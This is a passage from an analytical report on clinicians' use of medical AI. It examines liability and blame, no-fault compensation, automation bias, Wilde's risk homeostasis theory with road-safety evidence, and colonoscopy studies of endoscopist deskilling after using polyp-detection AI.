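Liability can also affect what a clinician decides when she disagrees with the software. The white paper argues that a doctor who rejects a recommendation will have to justify doing so if the patient is harmed, because the rejection would be an obvious subject for cross-examination. Following the advice carries some risk too. After one mock consultation, an obstetrician said that a panel of experts would blame her if the AI's output had distracted her from a scar that ruled out a vaginal birth.

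A simple model shows how unequal blame could distort decisions. Let p be the chance that the software is right when it disagrees with the doctor, F the blame she expects for following wrong advice, and R the blame she expects for rejecting advice that was right. If both mistakes do the patient the same harm, she should follow the advice when p is above 50%. If she wants only to minimise blame, she will follow it when

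p > F / (F + R)

If rejecting good advice brings twice as much blame as following bad advice, a doctor minimizes her expected blame by following the software whenever its chance of being right is above one third. Suppose it is right in 40% of its disagreements with her. Over 100 disagreements, always following it would produce 60 wrong decisions, and always rejecting it would produce 40. But if following bad advice brings one unit of blame and rejecting good advice brings two, following would bring 60 units and rejecting would bring 80. If she follows the software to protect herself, 20 more patients get the wrong decision. In a count of her errors, this would look just like automation bias, even though she had weighed the evidence and known that the software was probably wrong.

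The distortion would be reversed if people blamed doctors more for trusting a machine. With F twice R, a doctor would reject advice unless she was at least two-thirds sure it was right. Which case is closer to real life depends on how courts, employers and patients assign blame. The argument about cross-examination doesn't settle that, because it concerns only one kind of question in court. A barrister could just as easily ask why a doctor had followed a machine against her own judgement.

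Neither version gives a doctor much reason to look for what the software has missed. If it doesn't flag a patient, she has no recommendation to reject or disagreement to explain. She could also avoid the dilemma by not using the software, which Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to do if liability worries them enough. That would prevent automation bias, but patients would lose the benefit of good advice.

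### Compensation without blame

Holm and colleagues would separate compensation from fault. Under a no-fault scheme, a patient has to show only that the outcome was unexpected and harmful. Nobody has to establish why the software was wrong, whether the doctor should have noticed, or whether another system would have done better.

They argue that AI makes such a scheme more attractive. Suppose that without software, errors harm 100 patients, 30 of whom can prove negligence. With software, errors harm only 50, but just five can prove negligence because their doctors were reasonably following a good system. Patients are safer, but an injured patient's chance of compensation has fallen from 30% to 10%. These numbers are invented, but the effect follows if good software prevents many errors and makes the remaining ones easier to excuse.

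Suing the developer wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each identify 97% of patients with a dangerous cancer but miss different patients. Missing a case that the other system caught doesn't make a system defective, because each catches some cases that the other misses. A patient would struggle to show that anything was wrong with a system unless it made more errors than its competitors or systematically failed a particular type of patient.

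New Zealand has had a compensation scheme for personal injury since 1974. Patients there can't sue for damages, but they can claim for a treatment injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of their treatment. From 1992 until a reform in 2005, they had to show medical error. According to Holm and colleagues, the reforms gave more people access to compensation and raised its cost, the objection that most often stops other countries from introducing such schemes.

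Critics also argue that clinicians and hospitals will be less careful if they no longer fear being sued. But the experiments on accountability give no strong reason to think that liability does much to make clinicians check AI advice, and if it does little, removing it would do little harm in this respect. Doctors also fear things other than lawsuits, and one in the mock consultations worried about their registration with the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. Developers are a more serious concern, since a scheme that paid for all their mistakes would give them less reason to avoid making any. Holm and colleagues suggest that developers could contribute to the fund, which could sue them to recover its payments when poor design or manufacturing had caused the harm.

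### Can a clinician meet a duty to be aware of the bias?

Rules on medical AI often rely on the clinician as a safeguard. According to Lawton and colleagues, National Health Service guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under official guidance on that right, which Holm and colleagues quote, human involvement must be meaningful. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Once the article applies, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on those systems too much.

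*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Tech Policy Press) cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's objection that the law draws too simple a line between automated and human decisions, because automation bias can distort a process that a person officially controls. A doctor who approves every score without thinking never uses her authority to change the decision.

A short course could teach clinicians about automation bias, but noticing it in one's own decisions is much harder. Teaching the students in Skitka's study about it reduced only their commission errors. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, nearly all the participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis seem not to have noticed any contradiction, so a warning to take contradictions seriously would probably not have helped them. A clinician can therefore know about automation bias, sincerely try to avoid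 it, and still not notice when it affects her decision.

A duty to consider all the relevant data at least concerns something a clinician can do deliberately. But if this took an extra ten minutes per patient, a clinician who saw 20 patients a day would need another three hours and 20 minutes. A hospital that required it without providing the time would mostly ensure that someone had broken a rule whenever a patient was harmed.

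It is more reasonable to give hospitals and developers a duty to tell clinicians when to be suspicious of a system. In their white paper, Lawton and colleagues ask developers to explain what a system is for, where they have validated it, what its training data lack and how it sets its decision thresholds. For the pneumonia software, a warning not to trust a low score for a patient with asthma would have been useful, because the doctor could have acted on it while she was still seeing the man.

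## What does risk homeostasis claim, and has it held up?

If risk homeostasis is right, most safety measures will not lower the accident rate for long. Research on road traffic supports only the weaker idea of risk compensation. The share of added safety that people give up varies widely, from very little with seat belts to possibly all in one study of taxi brakes.

### Wilde's theory

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate is "ultimately dependent on one factor only", which he called the target level of risk. This is the amount of risk people are willing to accept in exchange for an activity's benefits. Drivers with a high target put up with some danger because they want to arrive early or enjoy the drive, not because they want to crash.

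In Wilde's fuller account, which appears in *Accident Models* (2011) in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, four expectations set a person's target level of risk. The target rises with the expected benefits of risky behaviour, such as saving time by speeding, and the expected costs of safe behaviour, such as an uncomfortable seat belt. It falls with the expected costs of risky behaviour, such as a fine, and the expected benefits of safe behaviour, such as an insurance discount for drivers who have no accidents.

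A driver continually compares the risk she perceives with her target level of risk. If better brakes make the road feel safer than she requires, she drives faster or follows more closely until the perceived risk matches the target. All drivers' choices together produce the year's accidents, which affect how dangerous the road seems, often after a delay. If drivers have overestimated how much the new brakes help, accidents increase, the road seems more dangerous, and they slow down again.

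Wilde compared this process to a thermostat. Opening a window cools a house only until the heating makes up the difference, and a lasting change requires a new setting. He therefore expected little from better engineering or driver training and favoured measures that lower the target, especially rewards for people who avoid accidents. He made an exception for risks that people consistently misjudge, where the actual risk can stay above or below their target, just as a faulty thermometer can keep a house too warm.

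The theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, not per kilometre. If a new motorway halves the risk per kilometre and people drive on it twice as fast, their risk per hour is unchanged. Wilde would still count this as homeostasis, even though each journey is safer.

### How Peltzman's argument differs

Peltzman's 1975 argument treated drivers as rational people who trade safety against "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and recklessness, as Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. A safety device makes intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it, much as shoppers buy more of something when its price drops. Unlike risk homeostasis, this argument doesn't assume that drivers have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it.

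Suppose a driver can make a journey at a low, medium or high speed. Her travel time counts as a loss of 20, 17 or 15 units, and her expected losses from crashes are 6, 10 or 18. The low speed is best, with a total loss of 26. A new device halves the crash losses to 3, 5 and 9, which makes the medium speed best, with a total of 22. Her expected crash losses have fallen from 6 to 5, but they would have fallen to 3 if she hadn't sped up, so she has given up two-thirds of the safety benefit. If the crash losses at medium speed had started at 14 instead of 10, she would have stayed at the low speed and kept the full benefit.

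Peltzman's model therefore predicts that drivers will tend to give up some safety, but not how much. He concluded from American data for 1947 to 1972 that they had given up all the safety that federal rules on seat belts, windscreens and other equipment should have added. He found that the rules had not reduced road deaths and that some of the deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. Peltzman believed the data showed a complete loss of the benefit, whereas Wilde's theory requires one.

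### Calculating the offset

The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that is lost to less careful behaviour:

offset = 1 − (actual benefit ÷ expected benefit)

Suppose a clinician misses 10% of findings, and an AI system independently catches half of those. Together they should miss 5%, an expected benefit of 5 percentage points. If the clinician relaxes and her own miss rate rises to 14%, the joint miss rate is 7%. The actual benefit is then 3 points, so her change in behavior offsets 40% of the expected benefit, which is partial risk compensation. If her own miss rate rises to 20%, the joint rate is back at 10% and the entire benefit is lost, which is full homeostasis.

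How much worse a clinician would have to get to cancel the system's benefit depends on what share of her misses it catches. If it caught 20%, a rise in her own miss rate from 10% to 12.5% would be enough. If it caught 90%, she would have to miss everything. Full homeostasis is hard to believe in that case, unless she offsets the benefit in some other way. With the first system, for example, she could keep her own miss rate at 10% but work 25% faster. She would then miss as many findings per hour as before, although each patient would be safer.

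Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, makes the same calculation in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), with a feedback parameter, f:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change

When changes in behavior offset 40% of a measure's expected safety benefit, f is −0.4, and under full homeostasis it is −1. If f is below −1, the measure increases risk. If f is above 0, the measure does more good than expected because people also become more careful. Wilde's theory requires f to settle at −1 for every measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk.

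### Taxis, Sweden and seat belts

The best-known test involved Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. Wilde's theory predicts that these brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run, because they do not change how much risk drivers accept. To test this, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without the brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* summarises their work.

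The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, a difference small enough to be chance. According to Vrolix, their drivers also went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Because the researchers had assigned the cars at random, these differences are good evidence that the brakes changed how people drove. The researchers attributed the change partly to drivers paying less attention because they felt safer.

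It is less clear whether the offset was complete. A German researcher had predicted that universal anti-lock brakes would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%, so no reduction in those crashes would mean a complete offset. However, Evans reports that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause in Munich were milder than the ones they prevented. In his interpretation, the brakes still reduced harm, but by less than expected. Vrolix reports that the researchers found no difference in severity when they analysed another year of the company's accidents. Chance could also hide an effect this small, since each group would need roughly 800 crashes to distinguish a true 10% reduction clearly from none.

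Accident totals can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to carelessness. In a study of American crashes that Vrolix describes, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on a wet road but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stopped sooner than the following driver expected. TRL, a British transport research organisation, suggests that many drivers get little benefit from anti-lock brakes even when they know about them. Neither explanation accounts for the faster driving in Munich, but either could mean that accident totals give too high an estimate of how much drivers changed their behaviour.

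Wilde's favourite example comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Many people expected more accidents, but road deaths fell sharply, then returned to their previous trend within one to two years, depending on the account. Iceland had a similar experience. In Wilde, Robertson and Pless's debate, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, the case for the theory is that drivers were more cautious until they found the roads were less dangerous than they had thought.

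This explanation of the temporary fall is convincing, but it doesn't require a target level of risk. Driving on the right is not inherently more dangerous than driving on the left, so almost any theory would predict that the accident rate would return to its trend once people were used to the change. Sweden's switch shows that people take more care when they feel in danger, but a test of homeostasis would require a change that permanently altered the danger of the roads.

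A seat-belt law is such a change. Lund and Zador (1984) observed drivers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland before and after police began enforcing one, and drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, over the same period. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and barely changed in Nova Scotia. They also recorded speed, following distance, whether drivers stopped at amber lights, and whether they turned left in front of oncoming traffic. These behaviours changed by similar amounts in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers drove more slowly on expressways after the law, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

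The study could have missed a small change, or a change in something the researchers did not record, such as attention. Full homeostasis would require a large change. Vrolix cites estimates that seat belts reduce a front-seat occupant's chance of death by 40% to 50%. To cancel that benefit, people who started wearing belts would have to have potentially fatal crashes 67% to 100% more often. It is hard to see how they could do so without driving noticeably faster, closer to other cars or more aggressively.

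Other research on seat belts has found some compensation. In a Dutch experiment, people who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when researchers made them wear one. After Britain's seat-belt law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, since other things could have changed at the same time. If drivers did become less careful, they increased the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, whom seat belts don't protect.

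### The critics and Wilde's replies

Peltzman's evidence has not held up well. Leon Robertson reanalysed it in 1977 and found numerous errors, and also found that the model failed to predict death rates from the years before the regulations. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) treats Peltzman's results as disproved. Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added more explanatory factors. They did find signs that drivers had become more dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists, but the effect was far too small to offset the fall in deaths among people in cars.

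The long decline in road deaths is a more direct problem for Wilde. According to Evans, Americans were more than ten times as likely to die per kilometre travelled in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde replied that the relevant figure is deaths per head, which he said had not fallen after allowing for periods of high unemployment. This reply is weak because drivers in 1988 would have had to travel ten times as fast as in 1921 for the risk per hour to stay the same while the risk per kilometre fell to a tenth. Road deaths per head have also fallen since then. In the United States, they dropped by more than half between the 1960s, when federal regulation began, and 2012.

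Wilde could answer that the target had fallen, because people now had more to lose or valued their safety more. He did think targets change. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde describes road deaths per head rising and falling with the economy in seven countries, and argues that people accept more risk when driving brings them more money and pleasure. But people also drive more in a boom, which would increase deaths per head even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed.

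The theory is very hard to test because the target can move. If accidents return to their old level after a safety measure, the target stayed the same, and if they don't, the target must have changed. A real test would have to measure the target before the accidents happen, and Vrolix notes that Wilde's theory doesn't explain how to do that. Hoyes argues in *Risk homeostasis theory* that studies comparing accidents before and after a change in the environment can show what happened to the accident rate, but not whether people have a target at all.

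Evans compares the theory's defenders to believers in a flat earth, and O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, reject outright Wilde's claim that road safety research had validated the theory. Evans bases his view on 24 comparisons between the safety people expected from a change and the safety they got, with values of f ranging from below −1 to above 0. Many of the classifications rest on his own judgement, and he marks several as uncertain. Even so, the theory requires f to be −1 every time, so it needs a special explanation for most of his comparisons.

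### How much support each claim has

Full homeostasis has failed as a general law. Evidence on seat belts and the long fall in road deaths contradict its original form. Supposing that the level of risk people accept has changed can reconcile the theory with this evidence, but makes it untestable if nobody measures that level. Changes in behaviour can still cancel nearly all of the safety benefit of a particular measure, as may have happened with anti-lock brakes in Munich, but this has to be shown case by case.

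Partial compensation has much better support, including from experiments that measured behaviour directly. In one experiment that Evans helped to run, drivers in a stationary car decided when it was too late to cross in front of an approaching car. Giving the stationary car faster acceleration added 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but drivers used up 0.37 seconds of it (74%) by accepting smaller gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them but still had a larger margin against skidding.

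Partial compensation is also uneven from person to person. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched all of Israel's speeding tickets for 2018 to 6,318 models of car. Models with systems that warn of a lane departure, a collision or a nearby pedestrian had roughly 11% to 14% more tickets than comparable models without them. The link appeared only among models whose drivers were prone to violations, as judged by their parking tickets. The data describe models, not individual drivers, and people who like to drive fast may choose better-equipped cars. But if the pattern is real, an average offset of 20% could mean that most people hardly change while a few change a great deal.

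The distinction between partial and complete compensation also matters outside traffic. Critics of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that prevents HIV infection, feared that people taking it would use condoms less and lose the benefit. Some studies suggest that condom use did fall, but Rojas Castro and colleagues find no evidence that changes in behaviour have undermined HIV prevention. They say a proper test would need a randomised trial comparing people who believe that a measure protects them with people who believe it doesn't. Such a trial would separate the effect of feeling protected from the effect of the protection itself, but it would be unethical if it meant deceiving people about their risk of HIV.

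### Why visible protection matters more

People can respond only to a change in the risk they perceive. Hedlund, in a review lecture published in 2000, describes risk compensation as "using up" additional safety, which people can't do deliberately unless they know they have it. Koller and Hoffrage (2015), in *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, say that better brakes encourage people to drive faster but shatterproof windscreens don't. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response.

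Accidents are too rare for drivers to learn about hidden protection from the accident rate, as Wilde's theory supposes they can. If a concealed device cut a driver's risk from one serious crash in 50 years to one in 100 years, she couldn't tell from her own experience and would go on driving as if the risk were unchanged. Wilde allowed an exception for cases like this, in which people consistently misjudge a risk, so even on his theory hidden protection could bring a lasting benefit.

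People do not always compensate for a safety measure they can see. Drivers put on a seat belt at the start of every journey, yet they seem to change little about how they drive. Evans's explanation is that a belt affects only what happens in a crash, which most drivers regard as unlikely. Better brakes change how the car feels every time the driver slows down, and they let her drive faster, which she may want to do. This fits Hedlund's conditions, as Vrolix summarises them, which are that people compensate more when they notice a measure, when it affects them, when they have a reason to change their behaviour and when they are free to do so.

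People can even overestimate how much a conspicuous safety measure protects them. A five-year American study that Evans describes compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit pedestrians about twice as often on the painted crossings, after adjusting for how many people used each kind. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. When researchers in Finland put reflector posts along randomly chosen sections of road, people drove faster there in the dark, and there was no sign of fewer accidents per kilometre.

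By the same reasoning, a clinician who sees a system catch mistakes every day has more reason to relax than one whose hospital runs the same check in the background. The second clinician has no reason to relax until the system first corrects her.

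## Do clinicians become less vigilant when a task is assumed to be safe?

Some clinicians probably take less care when a task seems safe, but most of the evidence is indirect. In one experiment, people's eyes moved less when AI marked polyps, but endoscopists using such systems do not seem to hurry. After Polish clinics introduced AI, their endoscopists found fewer growths in procedures done without it, which fits a lost habit better than risk homeostasis.

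### What would a clinician be regulating?

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis concerns the danger people accept for themselves, such as a driver's risk of crashing when taking a bend too fast. When a doctor hurries through reading a scan, the patient bears the consequences. Anyone applying the theory to medicine therefore has to say what clinicians hold steady instead of their own risk.

If clinicians keep some level of risk constant, the obvious candidate is the risk to their patients. Most clinicians care about this risk, but they can't measure it well. An endoscopist who misses a growth in a patient's bowel may not find out until it has become a cancer years later, if she finds out at all. She might feel that a new system makes her patients safer and relax a little, which would be risk compensation. But homeostasis requires her to return their risk to a fixed level, which she can hardly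 do when she doesn't know what the risk is.

She might instead be trying to avoid blame. She would probably be blamed more for ignoring a spot that the AI marked than for missing a growth that the AI also missed. If so, she would look more carefully at the marked spots and less carefully at everything else, which could raise or lower her patients' overall risk.

A clinician may instead want to save time. If she has 12 patients and wants to finish 24 minutes early, she might rely on the AI and cut each appointment from 20 minutes to 18. She stops speeding up once she has saved the 24 minutes, whether or not the AI catches what she now misses, so nothing returns her patients' risk to its old level.

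Any of these motives could explain shorter examinations. To show that feeling safe is the cause, researchers would have to change clinicians' beliefs about how well their patients are protected, while keeping the workload and the actual help the same.

### Prasad and Jena's "compensatory markers"

Prasad and Jena (2014), in *The Peltzman effect and compensatory markers in medicine*, suggest that risk compensation may explain why some sensible hospital safety measures fail in trials. They treat risk compensation and risk homeostasis as the same effect, but their argument depends only on risk compensation, which is the weaker claim.

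One of their examples is the rapid response team, a group that ward staff can call when a patient suddenly gets worse. Most hospitals have one, yet meta-analyses have not shown that these teams reduce hospital deaths. The teams may be unable to change the course of the illness. Another possible explanation is that the patient's own doctor, who may be best placed to deal with the problem, becomes less involved, or calls the team and moves on to other work.

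Another example is keeping an intensivist, a specialist in intensive care, in the hospital overnight. A large randomised trial compared this with having an intensivist available by telephone and found no improvement in deaths, length of stay, readmissions or discharges home. Prasad and Jena suggest that senior doctors may question their juniors' decisions less closely on the morning round if they believe a specialist has already supervised the case. They also acknowledge more ordinary explanations, such as too few patients in the trial, extra handovers between shifts, and intensive care that was already good.

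Their third case is a multicentre trial in which gowns and gloves failed to reduce drug-resistant infections. Staff wearing them might have washed their hands less often or come into closer contact with patients. This case most resembles driving, because gloves protect the wearer as well as the patient.

All three explanations are conjecture. Prasad and Jena report no observations of doctors deferring to a response team, of less thorough morning rounds or of unwashed hands, and a measure that fails in a trial may simply not work. They propose that trials should record "compensatory markers", which measure how people change their behaviour in response to a safety measure, much as cancer researchers already record tumour mutations to learn why a drug fails in some patients. A gown-and-glove trial, for example, could count how often staff wash their hands. If they washed less after gloves were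 introduced, gloves might still work as long as staff kept washing. Researchers could rule out less handwashing as the reason the gloves failed if staff washed as often as before.

Trials of HIV prevention have used reported sexual behavior as a marker of risk-taking. In one study of couples in which only one partner had HIV, the uninfected partners did not report riskier sex while taking preventive medicine.

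Prasad and Jena present the markers mainly as a way to explain failures. Successful trials need them too, because a measure can succeed even when part of its benefit is offset. This matters for AI, which often improves results while it is running.

### Time and gaze with the AI on

Colonoscopy offers some of the most direct measurements. The doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp. It can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to look behind every fold.

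Doctors do not seem to rush their inspection of the colon when they have AI. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that withdrawal took nine seconds longer with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, also recorded longer withdrawals while Norwegian endoscopists were using AI. The extra time doesn't prove that doctors search more carefully, since they may spend some of it checking boxes the AI has drawn around normal tissue.

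Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) found less reassuring results in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, which tracked people's eyes as they watched colonoscopy videos with and without AI. The 21 participants, whose experience of colonoscopy varied, each watched 29 video sequences under both conditions. With the AI, their eyes travelled a shorter distance and they misinterpreted normal lining more often. The software detected polyps faster than the participants did, but it did not shorten their reaction times.

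In a letter to *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that endoscopists wait for the AI's cues instead of searching systematically. That could explain the shorter eye travel, but the boxes may instead have drawn people's eyes straight to the right place. The reaction times are slight evidence against the waiting theory, because people who were only waiting for a box that appeared early might have responded sooner. The participants were also watching recordings, so they couldn't move the camera, and no patient would be harmed if they missed something. A study of gaze during live procedures, with a target of 52 participants, began in June 2024, and Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists it as completed.

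Where endoscopists look seems to affect what they find. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, describes a study in which 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses during two minutes of withdrawal. Looking more towards the edges of the image was associated with a higher detection rate. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a trial of a system that guides the endoscopist's gaze to the outer parts of the screen. Endoscopists found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with guidance and 39.2% without, although observation time was almost the same (8.4 minutes compared with 8). They knew when they were using the guidance, which may have made them try harder, but the result suggests that the quality of a search can change a great deal with little change in its length. Likewise, in the circuit-board experiment, students working with a robot spent as long on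 each image as those working alone but found fewer defects.

### Faster reading is not always careless reading

Reading time is just as ambiguous in radiology. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 73 diagnostic studies with a quantifiable main outcome, 9 measured time or efficiency. Researchers usually count time saved as a benefit, and sometimes it clearly is. In one study the review describes, AI compressed about an hour of a newborn's brain recording into roughly five seconds of sound. Listeners could tell whether there had been a seizure about as accurately as experienced specialists who interpreted the full recording.

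A radiologist may even be right to spend less time on scans that the AI classifies as normal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans contain a tumour, and the AI flags 45 of these along with 95 healthy scans. A tumour is then present in 32% of the 140 flagged scans but only 0.6% of the 860 classified as normal.

Working alone, the radiologist finds 40 of the 50 tumours (80%). With the AI, she moves some of her time from the "normal" scans to the flagged ones. If she now finds 90% of the 45 flagged tumours and 60% of the 5 unflagged ones, she finds 43.5 on average. She is less vigilant about the "normal" scans, but her patients are better off overall. If she had kept the saved time for herself and got no better at the flagged scans, she would have found only 39.

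Her reading time on the "normal" scans would be the same whether she had sensibly reallocated her attention or become less vigilant. To tell which, researchers also need to know how many tumours she finds in each group, so they must include some that the AI has missed.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured what endoscopists found without AI after they had become used to working with it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Cascella cites this study in connection with risk homeostasis.

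Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced polyp-detection AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the system came on automatically for examinations on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers looked back at diagnostic colonoscopies from about three months before the AI was introduced and three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre after its introduction. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

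The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

| Period | AI during the procedure | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Most of the endoscopists did worse, and four improved.

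Clinicians found advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, at about the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate fall.

If the decline is real, it also affects how to interpret other trials. Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, so the AI seems to help if the comparison is limited to the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI if the endoscopists in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it.

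### Did the AI cause the fall?

The study did not randomly assign centres or endoscopists to start using AI, so something else could have changed between the two periods. Poland did suspend its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382.

The endoscopists were not necessarily busier, since they had stopped doing the screening examinations. But the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. They were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, though they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. The rate fell in every category of reason for the examination, which makes a simple change in the mix of patients a less likely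 explanation, but the reason was unknown for 40% of the later group.

A change in patients would also explain why the rate with AI was lower than the original rate without it. If the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, both later rates, with and without AI, would be low even if the AI was still giving its usual modest help. Deskilling would also explain both rates. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped separate these explanations, but the study had none. The researchers also had no withdrawal times, so they couldn't tell whether the endoscopists had started to hurry. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

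The result also depends heavily on one centre, where the rate fell by 12.1 points from 39.7%. It fell by 8.4 points at the centre with the next highest starting rate, and by 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two, based on the published counts. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the larger falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without the centre with the largest fall, the overall rate would have dropped from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Excluding the largest fall is bound to make the effect look smaller, but a finding about clinicians in general shouldn't depend so much on one centre.

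Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about it, and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the study gives good reason to look for a loss of unaided performance but does not reliably estimate its size.

### What later studies found

Two other studies followed endoscopists for longer and found no overall decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, covers three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. The researchers compared 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without it, in patients matched for relevant characteristics. In the procedures without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over time, and those who started lower showed no significant change.

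Over three years, ordinary learning could hide a loss of skill. If an endoscopist improved by five points through experience and lost two through relying on AI, the study would show only a gain of three. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial contrasts the result with a decline "especially among less experienced endoscopists" in Poland, but all the Polish endoscopists were experienced.

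*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the group without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, AI could make endoscopists less vigilant for the most important findings while improving their overall detection rate. But a cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, so a difference this large may mean that the patients in the two groups still differed after matching.

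In the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, 13 endoscopists each performed colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while using it, and after it was removed. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total between 2021 and 2025. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with size judged by eye.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
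|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence about lasting effects. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. That range excludes the Polish study's best estimate, a 31% fall, but includes smaller falls.

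The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI, which would reconcile the results.

Compensation could explain the experienced Norwegian doctors' results. If they relaxed enough to miss about as many polyps as the AI added, their detection rate would stay flat during the AI phase and afterwards. But their withdrawals became longer with AI, which doesn't suggest relaxation. They may also have been good enough at finding polyps of this size to gain little from help, or have paid little attention to the AI's boxes.

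### Lost skill, lost habit or homeostasis?

The Polish endoscopists knew when the AI was off because no boxes appeared on the screen. If they had relaxed because the AI made colonoscopy safer, they had good reason to take more care again on days without it. Risk homeostasis therefore predicts that their detection rate on those days would return to its earlier level of about 28.4%. It was 22.4%, which is hard to explain with risk homeostasis if the AI caused the fall.

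A defender of risk homeostasis could reply that the endoscopists were slow to readjust, but then habit would explain the result better than a balancing of risks. A defender could also argue that the endoscopists had come to accept more risk to their patients. As with drivers, that claim can't be tested without measuring how much risk the endoscopists accepted before and after.

Deskilling fits better because it would worsen performance specifically when the system is absent. But a true loss of skill in recognizing adenomas would be surprising, because these doctors had decades of experience, had used AI for only a few months, and still performed 47% of the later procedures without it.

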